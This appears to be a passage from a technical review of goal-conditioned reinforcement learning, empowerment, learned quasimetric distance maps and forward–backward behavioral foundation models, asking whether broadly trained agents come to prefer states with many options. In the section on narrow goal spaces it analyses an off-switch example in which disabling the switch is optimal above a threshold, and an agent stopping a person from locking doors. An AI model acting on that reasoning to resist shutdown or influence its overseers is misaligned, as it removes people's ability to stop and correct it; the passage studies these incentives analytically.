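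Under stricter conditions, Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the representation keeps every feature that the agent controls or that affects its control. Their proof requires the relevant part of the world to be deterministic, and for any two of its states there must be some state from which the agent can reach both in the same number of steps. They present this as an advantage over learning features from a single reward, because those features may omit something a later task needs. But the agent also controls the dial, so a representation with this guarantee has to include it.

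Two states can also be equivalent as goals but offer very different options. Bastankhah and colleagues give the example of standing next to a door that is randomly locked or open. The agent can't influence which it is, so both states give the same information about how the agent got there, and they have the same representation as outcomes. Their representations as starting states differ because the agent can do much more when the door is open. To compare the options in two states, we need their representations as starting states.

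Levy and colleagues prove a related result about starting states. If a network compresses the agent's observations before the agent acts, no compression allows higher average empowerment than one that keeps everything needed to predict the next observation. For example, an agent that doesn't know where it is in a room may end up in much the same places whether it tries to move right or down. The result is a good reason to preserve detail about where the agent is, but it doesn't help decide which outcomes should count as goals.

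In large state spaces, there may be many features an agent can vary, so some methods use outside knowledge about which ones matter. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) uses the symmetries of the space the agent moves in, and describes earlier methods that use language or examples of desirable changes.

People can also supply this knowledge directly. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) gives the example of football, where running and kicking are relevant but sleeping and painting aren't, however distinct they are. In its method, a person watches short clips of the agent and labels each one with a relevant category or as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels. The agent is given a code that specifies a category, and it earns extra reward for behavior in that category. The codes are divided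 equally among the relevant categories so that the agent can't concentrate on the easiest one. In tests with simulated human labels, the method improved the variety of relevant skills, but it's unclear how well it would work with real people, who make mistakes and disagree.

### Goals that specify only part of the state

Designers often make the entire state the goal so that they don't have to choose features. In robot tasks, this can make success needlessly difficult. A robot that has to put a cube in a certain place must also match the exact arm position, gripper opening and joint speeds of a recorded state.

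*Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) gives the agent a full state and a query, a list of ones and zeros that specifies which variables have to match. The goal is the set of all states that match the given one on those variables. During hindsight relabeling, a state the agent reached is an example of success for any query. On the rooms map, being in $g_1$ with the dial at 7 satisfies the goals "be in $g_1$", "set the dial to 7" and both together.

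They tried this with five learning algorithms on five tasks in which a simulated robot handles objects. Average success on the official tasks rose from 24.5% with full-state goals to 55.0% with queries. An agent trained only on the features that mattered for each task reached 60.6%. In mazes where the state was already just a position, all three did about equally well, so the gain in the robot tasks probably comes from dropping variables that the task didn't require. The same trained network could also follow queries about the cube's orientation or the gripper, though it still had difficulty with queries that combined the cube's position and orientation.

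In this method, the distribution of queries acts as a prior over goal spaces. Vélez García and colleagues mostly used random queries, including combinations nobody would ask for. After training, however, a person can choose a query that leaves out the dial.

A variable that the query leaves out is free to change. If the query mentions only the cube, the robot succeeds even if it knocks over a cup on the way. *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) trains each skill to change a chosen variable and penalizes changes to any others. With the same number of skills carried out in sequence, the agent could reach about three times as many states as with the original methods. In later tasks whose goals named only some variables, it also avoided unwanted changes to the rest.

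An earlier method, DUSDi, instead minimized the mutual information between the skills and the variables they weren't supposed to change, but this doesn't necessarily prevent side effects. If every skill knocks over the same cup, the cup's state doesn't depend on which skill the agent used, so the mutual information is zero. The penalty used by Colaço Carr and colleagues does apply to knocking over the cup. But it protects each variable's present value, not the ability to change it, so a door that starts locked can stay locked without any penalty.

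### If the state records every action

The choice of features also matters for the theorems about POWER. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner describes an objection involving a student who blogs about each of their actions, though no one reads the blog. If the state includes the blog, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. Every state then has the same number of successors, so all states have equal POWER when rewards are drawn independently.

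Suppose the agent on the rooms map always has four buttons, some of which may do the same thing, and a log records every button it presses. In a room, all four buttons leave the agent where it is, but each produces a different log. If the state includes the log, the room's one-step empowerment rises from 0 to 2 bits, the same as at the hub, and every state on the map has $2n$ bits over $n$ steps. The agent still can't leave the room, but each sequence of useless button presses now counts as a separate outcome.

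Turner replies in the post that we can't add such distinctions at will. How a system encodes its observations and actions, and how the environment responds, determine which states it has. For a Pac-Man agent that sees only the game screen, being caught by the red ghost is not "5 googolplex" different final states. If it were, optimal agents would tend to run into the ghost, since most outcomes would involve being caught by it.

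That answers the objection that the results depend on how an observer describes the world, but some agents may themselves have access to a complete record of their actions. In forum exchanges, Turner accepted that if rewards can depend arbitrarily on such a record, most of them give the agent no reason to seek power. He replied that real goals are structured. People reward a game-playing agent for points or a robot for solving a puzzle, and they don't assign an unrelated value to every possible history of button presses.

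A critic in those exchanges answered that a detailed enough world may already contain a record of the agent's choices, such as a security camera's recording. Turner pointed out that a camera stops recording the agent's choices once the agent is destroyed, whereas the imagined log continues. The critic also suggested giving simple reward functions more weight. By then, both sides accepted that the conclusion depends on which goals are likely.

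In goal-conditioned training, designers specify $\phi$ and the goal prior, so we can look up which goals are likely. If $\phi$ leaves out the log, the hub again has more options than a room. If goals are complete states that include the log, the objection applies to the extent that the goals used in training have different logs.

### What a narrow goal space protects

A goal prior can be as broad as its goal space allows and still give the agent little reason to protect most of its options. In the second painting, where $g_1$ and $g_3$ are red, suppose the doors from the hub to $g_3$ and $g_4$ are about to lock permanently. This would halve the hub's average goal value from 0.9 to 0.45 if the goals are rooms, but leave it at 0.9 if they are colors, because the agent could still reach a red room and a blue one. An agent waiting at the hub to be given a color as its goal would therefore have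 no reason to keep those two doors open.

This assumes that the other doors always work. If each door independently jammed one time in ten, a second red door would raise the chance of reaching red from 90% to 99%. An agent may therefore have reason to protect options outside its goal space if they serve as backups for goals inside it.

Being shut down matters for almost any goal that the agent has to act to achieve. Suppose an off switch at the hub stops the agent with probability $p$ as it leaves, but the agent can first spend one step disabling the switch. Leaving at once is worth $0.9(1-p)$ and disabling the switch first is worth 0.81, so the agent should disable it if $p$ is above 0.1. This threshold is the same for every room and color, so narrowing the goal space wouldn't change it. Even an agent with a single known goal should disable the switch above that threshold, whether or not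 it wants options for their own sake.

The agent can learn an incentive to avoid shutdown only if, during training, shutdown occurs before it reaches its goal and its actions affect the chance of shutdown. If shutdown comes after the attempt has been scored, the agent gains nothing by preventing it.

Counting reward functions, as Turner and colleagues do for shutdown, can give a different answer. If rewards depend only on whether the agent is on or off, as many reward functions favor being off as being on, because swapping the two rewards reverses which one is favored. Turner notes that if every state had its own reward, the functions that favor being on could outnumber those that favor being off by a thousand to one or more.

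The value of resources depends on how much the goals require. Suppose each goal is to hold exactly $k$ coins, with every whole number from 0 to 10 equally likely, and the agent can drop coins but not find more. With ten coins it can meet every goal, and with none it can meet only one in eleven. If no goal requires more than three coins, a fourth doesn't let the agent meet any more goals.

Other people's choices can affect whether the agent reaches its goals, for example if somebody can lock the doors. The agent only needs to plan around that person if it can't influence them, but if it can, keeping them from locking a door it needs may become part of reaching its goal. Whether the person can still get to a room of their own doesn't matter to the agent unless its goals depend on it. Using the full state as the goal space wouldn't make the person's options matter, because their location would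 just be one more feature for the agent to control.

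## What do learned distance maps tell an agent about its options?

LEO learns a separate value for each of the 512 goals on its list. When any state can be a goal, no such list exists, so many methods instead train a network to estimate how many steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. This learned distance map covers every destination, whether or not the agent is going there. An agent could use it to find states that are close to many goals, but whether it has any reason to look for them depends on how it uses the map to choose its actions.

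### Goal values as distances

Suppose each step costs 1 until the agent reaches its goal, there is no discounting, and every action has a certain result. The highest total reward that an agent can get from state $s$ with goal $g$, written $V^*(s,g)$, is then minus the length of the shortest route. Reversing the sign gives a distance, $d(s,g) = -V^*(s,g)$, and for any intermediate state $w$ it obeys the triangle inequality:

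$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$$

The shortest route from $s$ to $g$ can't be longer than the shortest route from $s$ to $w$ followed by the shortest route from $w$ to $g$, because those two routes together are one way of getting from $s$ to $g$.

The way there and the way back may differ in length, as they do on a steep hill, so $d$ is a quasimetric rather than an ordinary distance. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* that, conversely, every quasimetric gives the optimal goal values of some environment. This structure appears only with many goals, because the values for a single goal can follow any pattern.

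The triangle inequality can also fail for an agent that isn't optimal. Suppose an agent on the rooms map can get from the start to the hub when the hub is its goal, and from the hub to $g_3$ when $g_3$ is its goal. But when it starts with $g_3$ as its goal, it enters $g_1$ by mistake and never reaches $g_3$. Its distance is 1 from the start to the hub and 1 from the hub to $g_3$, but infinite from the start to $g_3$.

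For an optimal agent, the distances are as follows, where ∞ means that there is no route.

| From | to $s$ | to $h$ | to $g_1$ | to $g_2$ | to $g_3$ | to $g_4$ | Mean over the rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start $s$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| hub $h$ | ∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| room $g_1$ | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

The last column, which isn't specific to any goal, ranks the hub first, the start second and the rooms last. The table also shows which steps the agent can't undo. Entering $g_1$ from the hub takes one step, but the distance back is infinite. An irreversible step doesn't always remove options, though. The agent can't return from the hub to the start either, yet the hub is at least as close to every room as the start is. To see whether a step removes options, we have to compare the distances to the goals before and after it.

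The method used to summarize these distances can change which state looks best. Suppose one state is a single step from three of the rooms and has no route to the fourth, while another is five steps from all four. The second looks better by mean distance, which is 5 for that state and infinite for the first. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, the first has the higher average goal value, 0.675 against 0.59, because discounting limits how much one unreachable goal can lower the average.

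### Learning the map by pushing states apart

Wang and colleagues' method, Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning (QRL), uses a network whose design guarantees the triangle inequality whatever its weights are. Training then solves

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s,g}\left[d_\theta(s,g)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_\theta(s,s') \le 1 \text{ for every observed step } s \to s'$$

Wang and colleagues train a distance map by pushing random pairs of states as far apart as possible while keeping states that the agent has moved between in one step at most 1 apart. They compare this to pulling on two objects joined by several chains. The objects stop moving apart when the shortest chain is taut, so the distance between them is the length of that chain.

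On the rooms map, the observed steps from the start to the hub and from the hub to $g_3$ limit the distance from the start to $g_3$ to at most 2, and training raises it to exactly 2. No observed step leads out of $g_1$, so nothing limits the distance from $g_1$ to the hub, and training keeps increasing it, though in practice the objective gives less weight to distances that are already large. Wang and colleagues prove that this method recovers the true distances if the world is deterministic and the data cover it well enough.

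Without good coverage, the map leaves out untried routes. If the agent has never used the direct door to $g_1$, the network will put $g_1$ two steps from the start, and the hub will look more central than it is.

One test of QRL used a simulated car that has to climb a hill, where gravity and momentum make many moves hard to reverse. The goals were the hilltop and nine other combinations of position and speed. On the nine other goals, QRL scored 85.6 out of 100, and 73.3 when a symmetric distance replaced the quasimetric. For the hilltop alone, the symmetric version did just as well. Q-learning, a standard method, scored 22.1 on the nine goals with an ordinary network and 85.5 with a quasimetric one, so most of the gain in control came from the network's design. QRL still learned the distances faster and in finer detail.

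### When results are random

QRL's constraint gives misleading distances in a random world, because it counts a chance step as one that the agent can repeat at will. If the hub's doors send the agent into a random room, the data still contain steps from the hub to all four rooms. QRL would therefore put each room at a distance of 1, as if the agent could choose its room, although the hub now has no empowerment. The expected number of steps to a chosen room would be no better as a measure. It is infinite, because the agent usually ends up in another room and stays there.

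Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, define a distance that avoids both problems:

$$d(s,g) = \min_\pi \log \frac{p^\pi(g \mid g)}{p^\pi(g \mid s)}$$

Here $p^\pi(g \mid s)$ is the discounted occupancy of $g$ for an agent that starts in $s$, counting the starting state (a rescaled version of the successor measure). The agent spends no time at $g$ until it first arrives, and from then on it is in the same position as an agent that started there. The occupancy from $s$ is therefore the occupancy from $g$ multiplied by $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^H]$, where $H$ is the number of steps until the agent first reaches $g$, and $\gamma^H$ is zero if it never does. The distance is minus the logarithm of the largest achievable $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^H]$.

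The triangle inequality follows much as before. If an agent goes to $w$ first and then to $g$, its expected discount is the one for reaching $w$ times the one for reaching $g$ from $w$. The best policy for $g$ does at least as well, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

If an action taken in a given state always has the same result, this distance is the number of steps multiplied by $\log(1/\gamma)$, so dividing by that factor converts it to steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a hub with working doors is 1 step from each room. With the faulty doors the distance is 14.2 steps, because an agent that reaches its room a quarter of the time does about as well as one that always reaches it 13 steps later.

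The occupancy in the numerator corrects for states where the agent can't stay. An agent that starts at the hub has to leave at once, so its occupancy of the hub is only 0.1. If it begins at the start state instead, its occupancy of the hub is 0.09. Calculating distance from 0.09 alone would put the hub almost 23 steps from the start state. The same calculation with 0.1 puts the hub almost 22 steps from itself, and subtracting this second distance from the first gives the correct distance of 1.

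Myers and colleagues estimate the occupancies by contrastive learning, which Liu and colleagues also used in their single-goal experiments. They then train a quasimetric network on the differences between the contrastive network's outputs. They tested the method on a navigation task with recordings of four kinds of route, where many goals required the agent to join pieces of different routes. The agent reached about 80% of randomly chosen goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. In one of the larger mazes with a simulated walking robot, the method reached 63.6%, compared with 51.5% for QRL. A single-stage version, which trains the quasimetric network directly with the contrastive objective, reached 74.5%.

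Contrastive learning measures how soon the agents in the recordings reached a state, which may be much later than necessary. If those agents rarely entered $g_3$ from the hub, $g_3$ will look far from the hub. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, correct this with two more conditions. The first is that the distance from a state to the same state with an action already chosen is zero, because the agent can choose any action at once. By the triangle inequality, a state is then no further from a goal than the same state with its best action chosen. The second is that the distance after an action is consistent with the distances from the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. They prove that enforcing these conditions leads to the optimal distances, even in random worlds and with poor recordings,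 if the data cover all states and actions.

### Hitting times and doorways

Empowerment also has an interpretation in terms of how long an agent takes to reach a state, but the unit of time is unusual. In a lemma by Ji and colleagues, the agent makes repeated attempts from the same state $s_0$. In each attempt it follows one skill until it is stopped at a random time, then returns to $s_0$ and tries again. Let $N(s_+)$ be the number of attempts until one ends in $s_+$ if the agent draws a new random skill each time, and $N(s_+ \mid z)$ the number if it always uses skill $z$. Then

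$$I(Z;S_+) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \mathbb{E}[N(s_+)] - \log \mathbb{E}[N(s_+ \mid z)]\right]$$

The proof uses the fact that if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the agent needs $1/p$ attempts on average. The difference of logarithms is therefore $\log p(s_+ \mid z) - \log p(s_+)$, and its average is the mutual information. For the best set of skills, this mutual information equals potential empowerment.

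An agent at the hub that picks a room at random for each attempt ends in $g_3$ with probability 0.9/4, so it needs 4.44 attempts on average to get there. If it commits to $g_3$, it needs 1.11. Committing therefore cuts the number of attempts by a factor of four, or 2 bits. In the remaining tenth of attempts, the agent is stopped before it leaves the hub and committing makes no difference, so the average reduction is 1.8 bits. In a room, committing to a skill never reduces the number of attempts.

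So empowerment measures how much the choice of skill matters, not how close the agent is to things. The agent with 1,024 skills that all end within a millimetre of each other also saves many attempts by committing to one. Ji and colleagues give a second version of the result that is closer to travel time, in which the agent continues with a new random skill from wherever it was stopped instead of returning to $s_0$. In this version, committing to the first skill reduces Myers's temporal distance, in expectation, by exactly the information that skill carries about the agent's later position.

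In their grids with two halves and a door, potential empowerment peaked at the door with the longer horizon ($\gamma = 0.95$). With the shorter one ($\gamma = 0.5$), the peak stayed at the door unless the door was in a corner, in which case it moved to the centre of each half. Only 6% of attempts last four steps or more at $\gamma = 0.5$, compared with 81% at $\gamma = 0.95$, so an agent with the shorter horizon hardly ever gets from a corner to the far squares on either side. The second version of empowerment, with continuing attempts, was also highest at the doors.

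Doorways have a low mean distance for a simpler reason. If an agent moves $k$ steps from the door into one half, every trip to the other half becomes $k$ steps longer, while trips within its own half become at most $k$ steps shorter. If the halves are equally large, no square has a smaller mean distance than the door, even if the door is in a corner. A complete and accurate distance map therefore contains enough information to find a world's bottlenecks, even if nobody trained the network to find them.

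### How accurate the maps are

Much recent work on these maps is offline, meaning the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. In *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability*, Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026) argue that QRL's limits on single observed steps give too little information about other possible movements. Their method, ReQRL, uses the recordings to estimate how far the agent could move in any direction over several steps, and where the walls are. It then limits how fast the learned distance may change along those movements. The table gives success rates in simulated mazes for three quasimetric methods and for OTA and GAS, two strong methods of other kinds.

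| Robot, maze and recordings | QRL | EikHiQRL | ReQRL | OTA | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| point, large, long routes | 88% | 83% | 98% | 97% | 72% |
| ant, giant, long routes | 0% | 56% | 77% | 35% | 47% |
| ant, large, undirected exploration | 0% | 9% | 83% | 79% | 92% |
| humanoid, large, short pieces of route | 3% | 63% | 89% | 56% | 82% |
| humanoid, giant, long routes | 1% | 80% | 86% | 95% | 86% |

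ReQRL and EikHiQRL split long trips into waypoints and QRL doesn't, so QRL's low scores don't show that its map was worthless. Comparing ReQRL with EikHiQRL is a fairer test of the maps, because the two share most of their other parts. Yamada and colleagues also tested a car that can't move sideways. In the giant maze with long routes, the car reached 60% of its goals with ReQRL, 40% with GAS and 13% with EikHiQRL.

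A distance map can be better for reaching goals without being a quasimetric. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found that ordinary networks give high values to places that are near the goal in a straight line but on the other side of a wall. A quasimetric network avoided this error even when trained with a different objective. But QRL almost never succeeded at tasks with a robot arm, and the quasimetric design tended to lower success there. Their network encodes states and goals separately and uses the straight-line distance between the two codes. The resulting distance from state to goal doesn't have to obey the triangle inequality, and the distance from a state to itself may not be zero. With this network, their full method had the best results on 20 of 22 datasets.

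These errors also matter for judging options. If values leak through walls, a square beside a wall will look close to goals that are a long walk away, and the network's average over goals will overrate the square.

Maps learned from images are rougher still. In *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a quasimetric to the fixed image features of an existing world model, LeWM. This raised success rates on three tasks by 14.7, 24.0 and 30.0 percentage points compared with planning with LeWM. In a point maze, however, the agent reached only 11.3% of its goals, while simple imitation of the recordings reached 28.7%. On an object-pushing task, the learned distance between states had a correlation of 0.845 with the number of recorded steps between them, over 20,000 pairs. A single recorded step reduced the learned distance to a later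 state in 81% of cases. Some of the rest may be errors in the map and some may be real detours, since the recordings weren't always direct.

### From a map to a preference

It is tempting to conclude that an agent whose network encodes which states are central will prefer to be in them. But the policy in these methods uses only one column of the distance table at a time. Wang and colleagues train it to minimize

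$$\mathbb{E}_{s,g}\left[d(s', g)\right]$$

where $s'$ is the state that the chosen action leads to. The average runs over all goals, but the policy sees the goal before it picks the action. With the goal $g_1$, the direct door leaves a distance of 0 and the hub leaves 1, so the agent takes the direct door. It ignores the fact that the hub is closer to the other three rooms.

Yuan and colleagues' training rule even discourages the detour. It copies recorded actions with a weight that increases with

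$$d(s,g) - \left[k + d(s_k,g)\right]$$

where $s_k$ is the state after $k$ recorded steps. For the goal $g_1$, entering the room directly scores $1 - (1 + 0) = 0$, and stepping to the hub scores $1 - (1 + 1) = -1$. Methods that choose waypoints work in a similar way. ReQRL, for example, scores a waypoint by how much closer it is to the given goal, so its agent may pass through many doorways without ever choosing one for the number of places it leads to.

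The distances to different goals also assume that the agent behaves differently for each goal. Myers and colleagues note that, in general, no single policy is optimal for reaching all goals. The hub's mean distance of 1 averages four trips, but the agent can make only one of them.

To turn the map into a preference, the agent would have to choose actions by an average over goals. This could be a small change to the agent in *Dual Advantage Fields* (Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026), which estimates values as a product of two learned vectors, $V(s,g) = \psi(s)^\top\phi(g)$. For a fixed goal, $\phi(g)$ is therefore the direction in which the value increases. The agent predicts how each action will change $\psi$ and favors actions whose effect points along $\phi(g)$. In one task, this correctly led a gripper to go to a cube first instead of straight to where the cube had to end up. To choose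 by an average over goals, the agent could replace $\phi(g)$ with the average of $\phi$ over those goals.

If we replace $\phi(g)$ with its average over the goals, $\bar\phi$, the product becomes the average value over all goals:

$$\psi(s)^\top \bar\phi = \mathbb{E}_g\left[V(s,g)\right]$$

With their reward of −1 per step and accurate estimates, this ranks states in the same order as average goal value. The network that sends the agent through the direct door when its goal is $g_1$ would then send it to the hub. Their training doesn't make this replacement, but a designer could make it without training a new map.

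An agent with no goal yet would have good reason to use this average. An agent that already has the goal $g_1$ would use it only if the designer added it to the reward. Suppose the agent earns the discounted reward for reaching $g_1$ plus $\beta$ times the average goal value of the first state it moves to. The direct door is then worth $0.9 + 0.25\beta$ and the hub is worth $0.81 + 0.9\beta$, so the agent takes the detour through the hub only if $\beta$ is above about 0.14. Ordinary goal training sets $\beta$ to zero, however accurate the map is.

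## Do agents with a policy for every reward function prefer states with many options?

A distance map covers goals of the form "be in this state". People may also want an agent to go to the nearer of two places, stay out of a third, or run with its arms raised. Zero-shot reinforcement learning prepares one agent for all such tasks. The agent first learns how its world works without rewards. It must then act well as soon as someone supplies a reward function, and *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rules out further training or planning at that point. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* that goal-reaching is the special case in which each reward function rewards reaching a single goal.

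Behavioral foundation models are agents with a policy for every reward function, or at least for a very large family of them. If broad training alone made agents prefer states with many options, we would expect these models to show that preference.

### One network, many policies

Many of these agents use forward–backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced. The method starts from the successor measure, the discounted number of visits to each state $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$:

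$$M^\pi(s,a,s') = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t P(s_t = s' \mid s, a, \pi)$$

This contains no rewards. To get the value of an action for a reward function $r$, we multiply the visits to each state by its reward and add up the results.

A table of visits for every policy would be far too large, so Touati and Ollivier train two networks that each output a vector of $d$ numbers. The forward vector $F(s,a,z)$ summarizes where the agent will go, and the backward vector $B(s')$ summarizes how an agent gets to $s'$. The code $z$, also $d$ numbers long, selects the policy. Training aims for

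$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') = F(s,a,z)^\top B(s'), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

A new reward function is turned into a code by weighting each state's backward vector by its reward:

$$z_r = \sum_{s'} r(s')\,B(s')$$

The value of an action for $r$ under policy $\pi_z$ is then $F(s,a,z)^\top z_r$. If the agent uses $z_r$ as its code, this is exactly the score that its policy maximizes. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own values can't be improved, so it is optimal for $r$. (In a large world, the sum becomes an average over recorded states, and $F$ corrects for how often each state appears in the recordings.)

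On the rooms map, suppose the agent earns rewards only in the rooms, at every step it spends there. Four numbers are then enough. $B(g_1)$ is $(1,0,0,0)$, the other rooms follow the same pattern, and the start and the hub get zeros. A code is just the list of rewards for the four rooms. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that enters $g_1$ from the start makes 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted visits to it. Through the hub, it makes 8.1 visits to whichever room its code favors. The scores at the start are:

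| Task | Code | Enter $g_1$ | Enter $g_2$ | Go to the hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach $g_1$ | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 8.1 |
| reach $g_3$ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| different rewards in three rooms | (0.5, 0, 0.8, 0.2) | 4.5 | 0 | 6.48 |
| reach any room | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| none | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent can handle the mixed rewards in the third row without having trained on them. Given the goal $g_1$, it takes the direct door, as a goal-trained agent does.

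### Rewards that the features can't express

Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact representation exists if $d$ is at least the number of state–action pairs. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that $d$ can't be smaller than this if the representation has to be exact for all rewards. In a continuous world, $d$ would have to be infinite. If $d$ is too small, the predicted values for some reward functions can be arbitrarily far off.

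Real systems have to use fewer numbers, so they can't represent every reward function exactly. Touati and Ollivier show that if $B$ is fixed and $F$ is trained perfectly for it, the agent acts optimally for the closest reward function, in the least-squares sense, that the features can express. Suppose the features encode only color, with $g_1$ and $g_3$ red and the other rooms blue. A reward of 1 in $g_3$ is then approximated as a reward of 0.5 in each red room. The agent goes from the start to $g_1$, which is nearer, and never earns anything. A reward of 1 in $g_1$ and −1 in $g_3$ cancels out, so the agent treats it as no reward.

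Low-dimensional features tend to keep broad, long-lasting differences and blur local ones. In a grid maze with $d = 25$, the agent often stopped next to its goal. Designers who know which features matter can train $B$ on those alone. This makes the model smaller, but it can't account for rewards that depend on anything else.

### Task codes as a goal prior

Training provides no rewards, so the algorithm has to make up tasks by drawing codes at random. The distribution of codes plays the same role as the goal prior in goal training. Touati and Ollivier used a rescaled Gaussian, and suggested using the codes of likely rewards instead when designers know something about the rewards. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) sets an explicit prior over tasks and trains for the best average performance under it. It shows that VISR, the skill-discovery method whose codes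 are directions, almost computes the best features for a prior of pure noise, although VISR's designers weren't aiming for that.

The best features may depend little on whether the agent is trained on goals or general rewards. In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) derives the features that give the best average performance for three kinds of task: reaching a random goal, dense random rewards and a few scattered rewards. The same features are best for all three, though the proof assumes that the agent stays close to a reference policy.

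Drawing codes uniformly from all directions sounds neutral, but most directions may correspond to nothing the agent can influence. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, work out the cost. Let $\psi^\pi$ be the discounted total of the features that an agent encounters under policy $\pi$, so that its return for code $z$ is $z^\top \psi^\pi$. For codes of length 1 drawn uniformly, the variance of this return across policies is, on average,

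$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda_i$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of $\psi^\pi$ along its principal directions. If the variances add up to 2, the average is 0.5 with 4 dimensions and 0.02 with 100. All policies then look about equally good, and noise drowns out the differences.

Bendib and colleagues instead pick a random piece of a recording, add up its discounted features and use the direction of the sum as the code. This method improved performance on new tasks by 20% on average. It also makes the prior depend on what the recorded agents happened to do. If they spent nearly all their time in $g_1$, nearly all the codes will be codes for $g_1$.

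### How well these agents work

In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) used forward–backward representations to reach 85% of the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning, given good recordings. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) took on a much harder problem, a simulated humanoid whose state has 358 numbers and whose actions have 69. Their agent, Meta Motivo, practiced in a simulator and had 29 hours of human motion capture to imitate. Its codes were a mixture of recorded motions, states it had visited and uniform random directions.

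Meta Motivo scored 61% as much as agents trained from scratch for each of 45 reward functions. It reached 48% of 50 target poses, compared with 98% for agents each trained on a single pose, and could follow 83% of motions it hadn't seen. With 288 million parameters instead of 25 million, these figures rose to 72%, 66% and 84%. Meta Motivo can't see its surroundings or handle objects, and it struggles with movements on the ground.

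Human judges found Meta Motivo's movements more natural than those of the specialized agents in 83% of the reward tasks, although no reward function mentioned naturalness. Meta Motivo moves this way because a term in its training rewards resemblance to the recorded motions. A term like this could also produce behavior that looks like option-seeking. If the recorded agents had always gone to $g_1$ through the hub, an agent trained to resemble them might do the same, regardless of how many rooms the hub led to.

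Several groups have found simpler or more reliable ways to build these agents. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) learn the features by predicting the next state's features. On its own, this made the features of different states increasingly alike, which shrinks the set of rewards the features can express. When they added a penalty that keeps the features distinct, the method matched or beat more complicated ones, and it still worked on recordings that covered little of the world.

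In the original method, $F$ describes the future under a policy that $F$ itself defines. Zheng and colleagues remove this circularity by learning $F$ for one fixed policy, usually the one that produced the recordings, and then applying one step of policy improvement for each reward. Their version did 24% better on average across ten simulated domains, two of which used camera images.

Another source of error is the step from reward to code. Most systems fit the reward by least squares, so if high rewards are rare, the fit mainly reflects the many states with low rewards. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) adjust the code to separate high-reward states from low-reward ones, which helped on 42 of the 45 humanoid rewards without retraining. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), also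 without retraining the networks, use $F$ and $B$ to estimate how often each code's policy would visit the recorded states. They then search for a code with a high estimated return on those states.

### Measuring options with the model

A model with a value for every task can also estimate how many tasks a state is good for. We only have to average the best score over codes:

$$\bar V(s) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z\right]$$

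With the codes for the four rooms, this average is 9 at the hub, 8.55 at the start and 2.5 in a room. These values are ten times the earlier average goal values because the agent now collects its reward at every step instead of once. With codes for random rewards, the average is close to POWER. Computing the average requires no new training.

Blurring local detail may even help here. The agent with 1,024 skills that all end within a millimetre of each other has high empowerment, but a model with smooth features would give those end points nearly the same value under any code.

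The average is useful for comparing states only if the values themselves can be compared between states, and an agent can act correctly even when they can't. Touati and Ollivier describe an agent on a ring that can step left, step right or stay. $F$ is the point on the circle where the agent will be after its action, $B$ is the point where the goal is, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Two numbers are enough to represent each point, and the best action always has the highest score, so the agent can reach every goal optimally. But the scores aren't discounted visits, and the construction doesn't ensure that they can be compared between states in a less symmetrical world.

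Models also differ in which values they learn. If the fixed policy in Zheng and colleagues' version chose its exits at random, going to the hub for $g_3$ would score only 8.1/4 = 2.025 from the start, because the estimate is based on a random choice of room afterwards. The agent would still reach $g_3$, since it picks the best action again at the hub. But the average at the start would be 5.51 instead of 8.55, greatly understating how useful the start is.

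### Acting on an unclear task

None of the policies in such a model maximizes $\bar V$. Tirinzoni and colleagues' training, for example, includes the objective

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{z,s}\left[F(s, \pi(s,z), z)^\top z\right]$$

As in goal-conditioned training, the policy sees its code before it acts, so it has no reason to prepare for other tasks.

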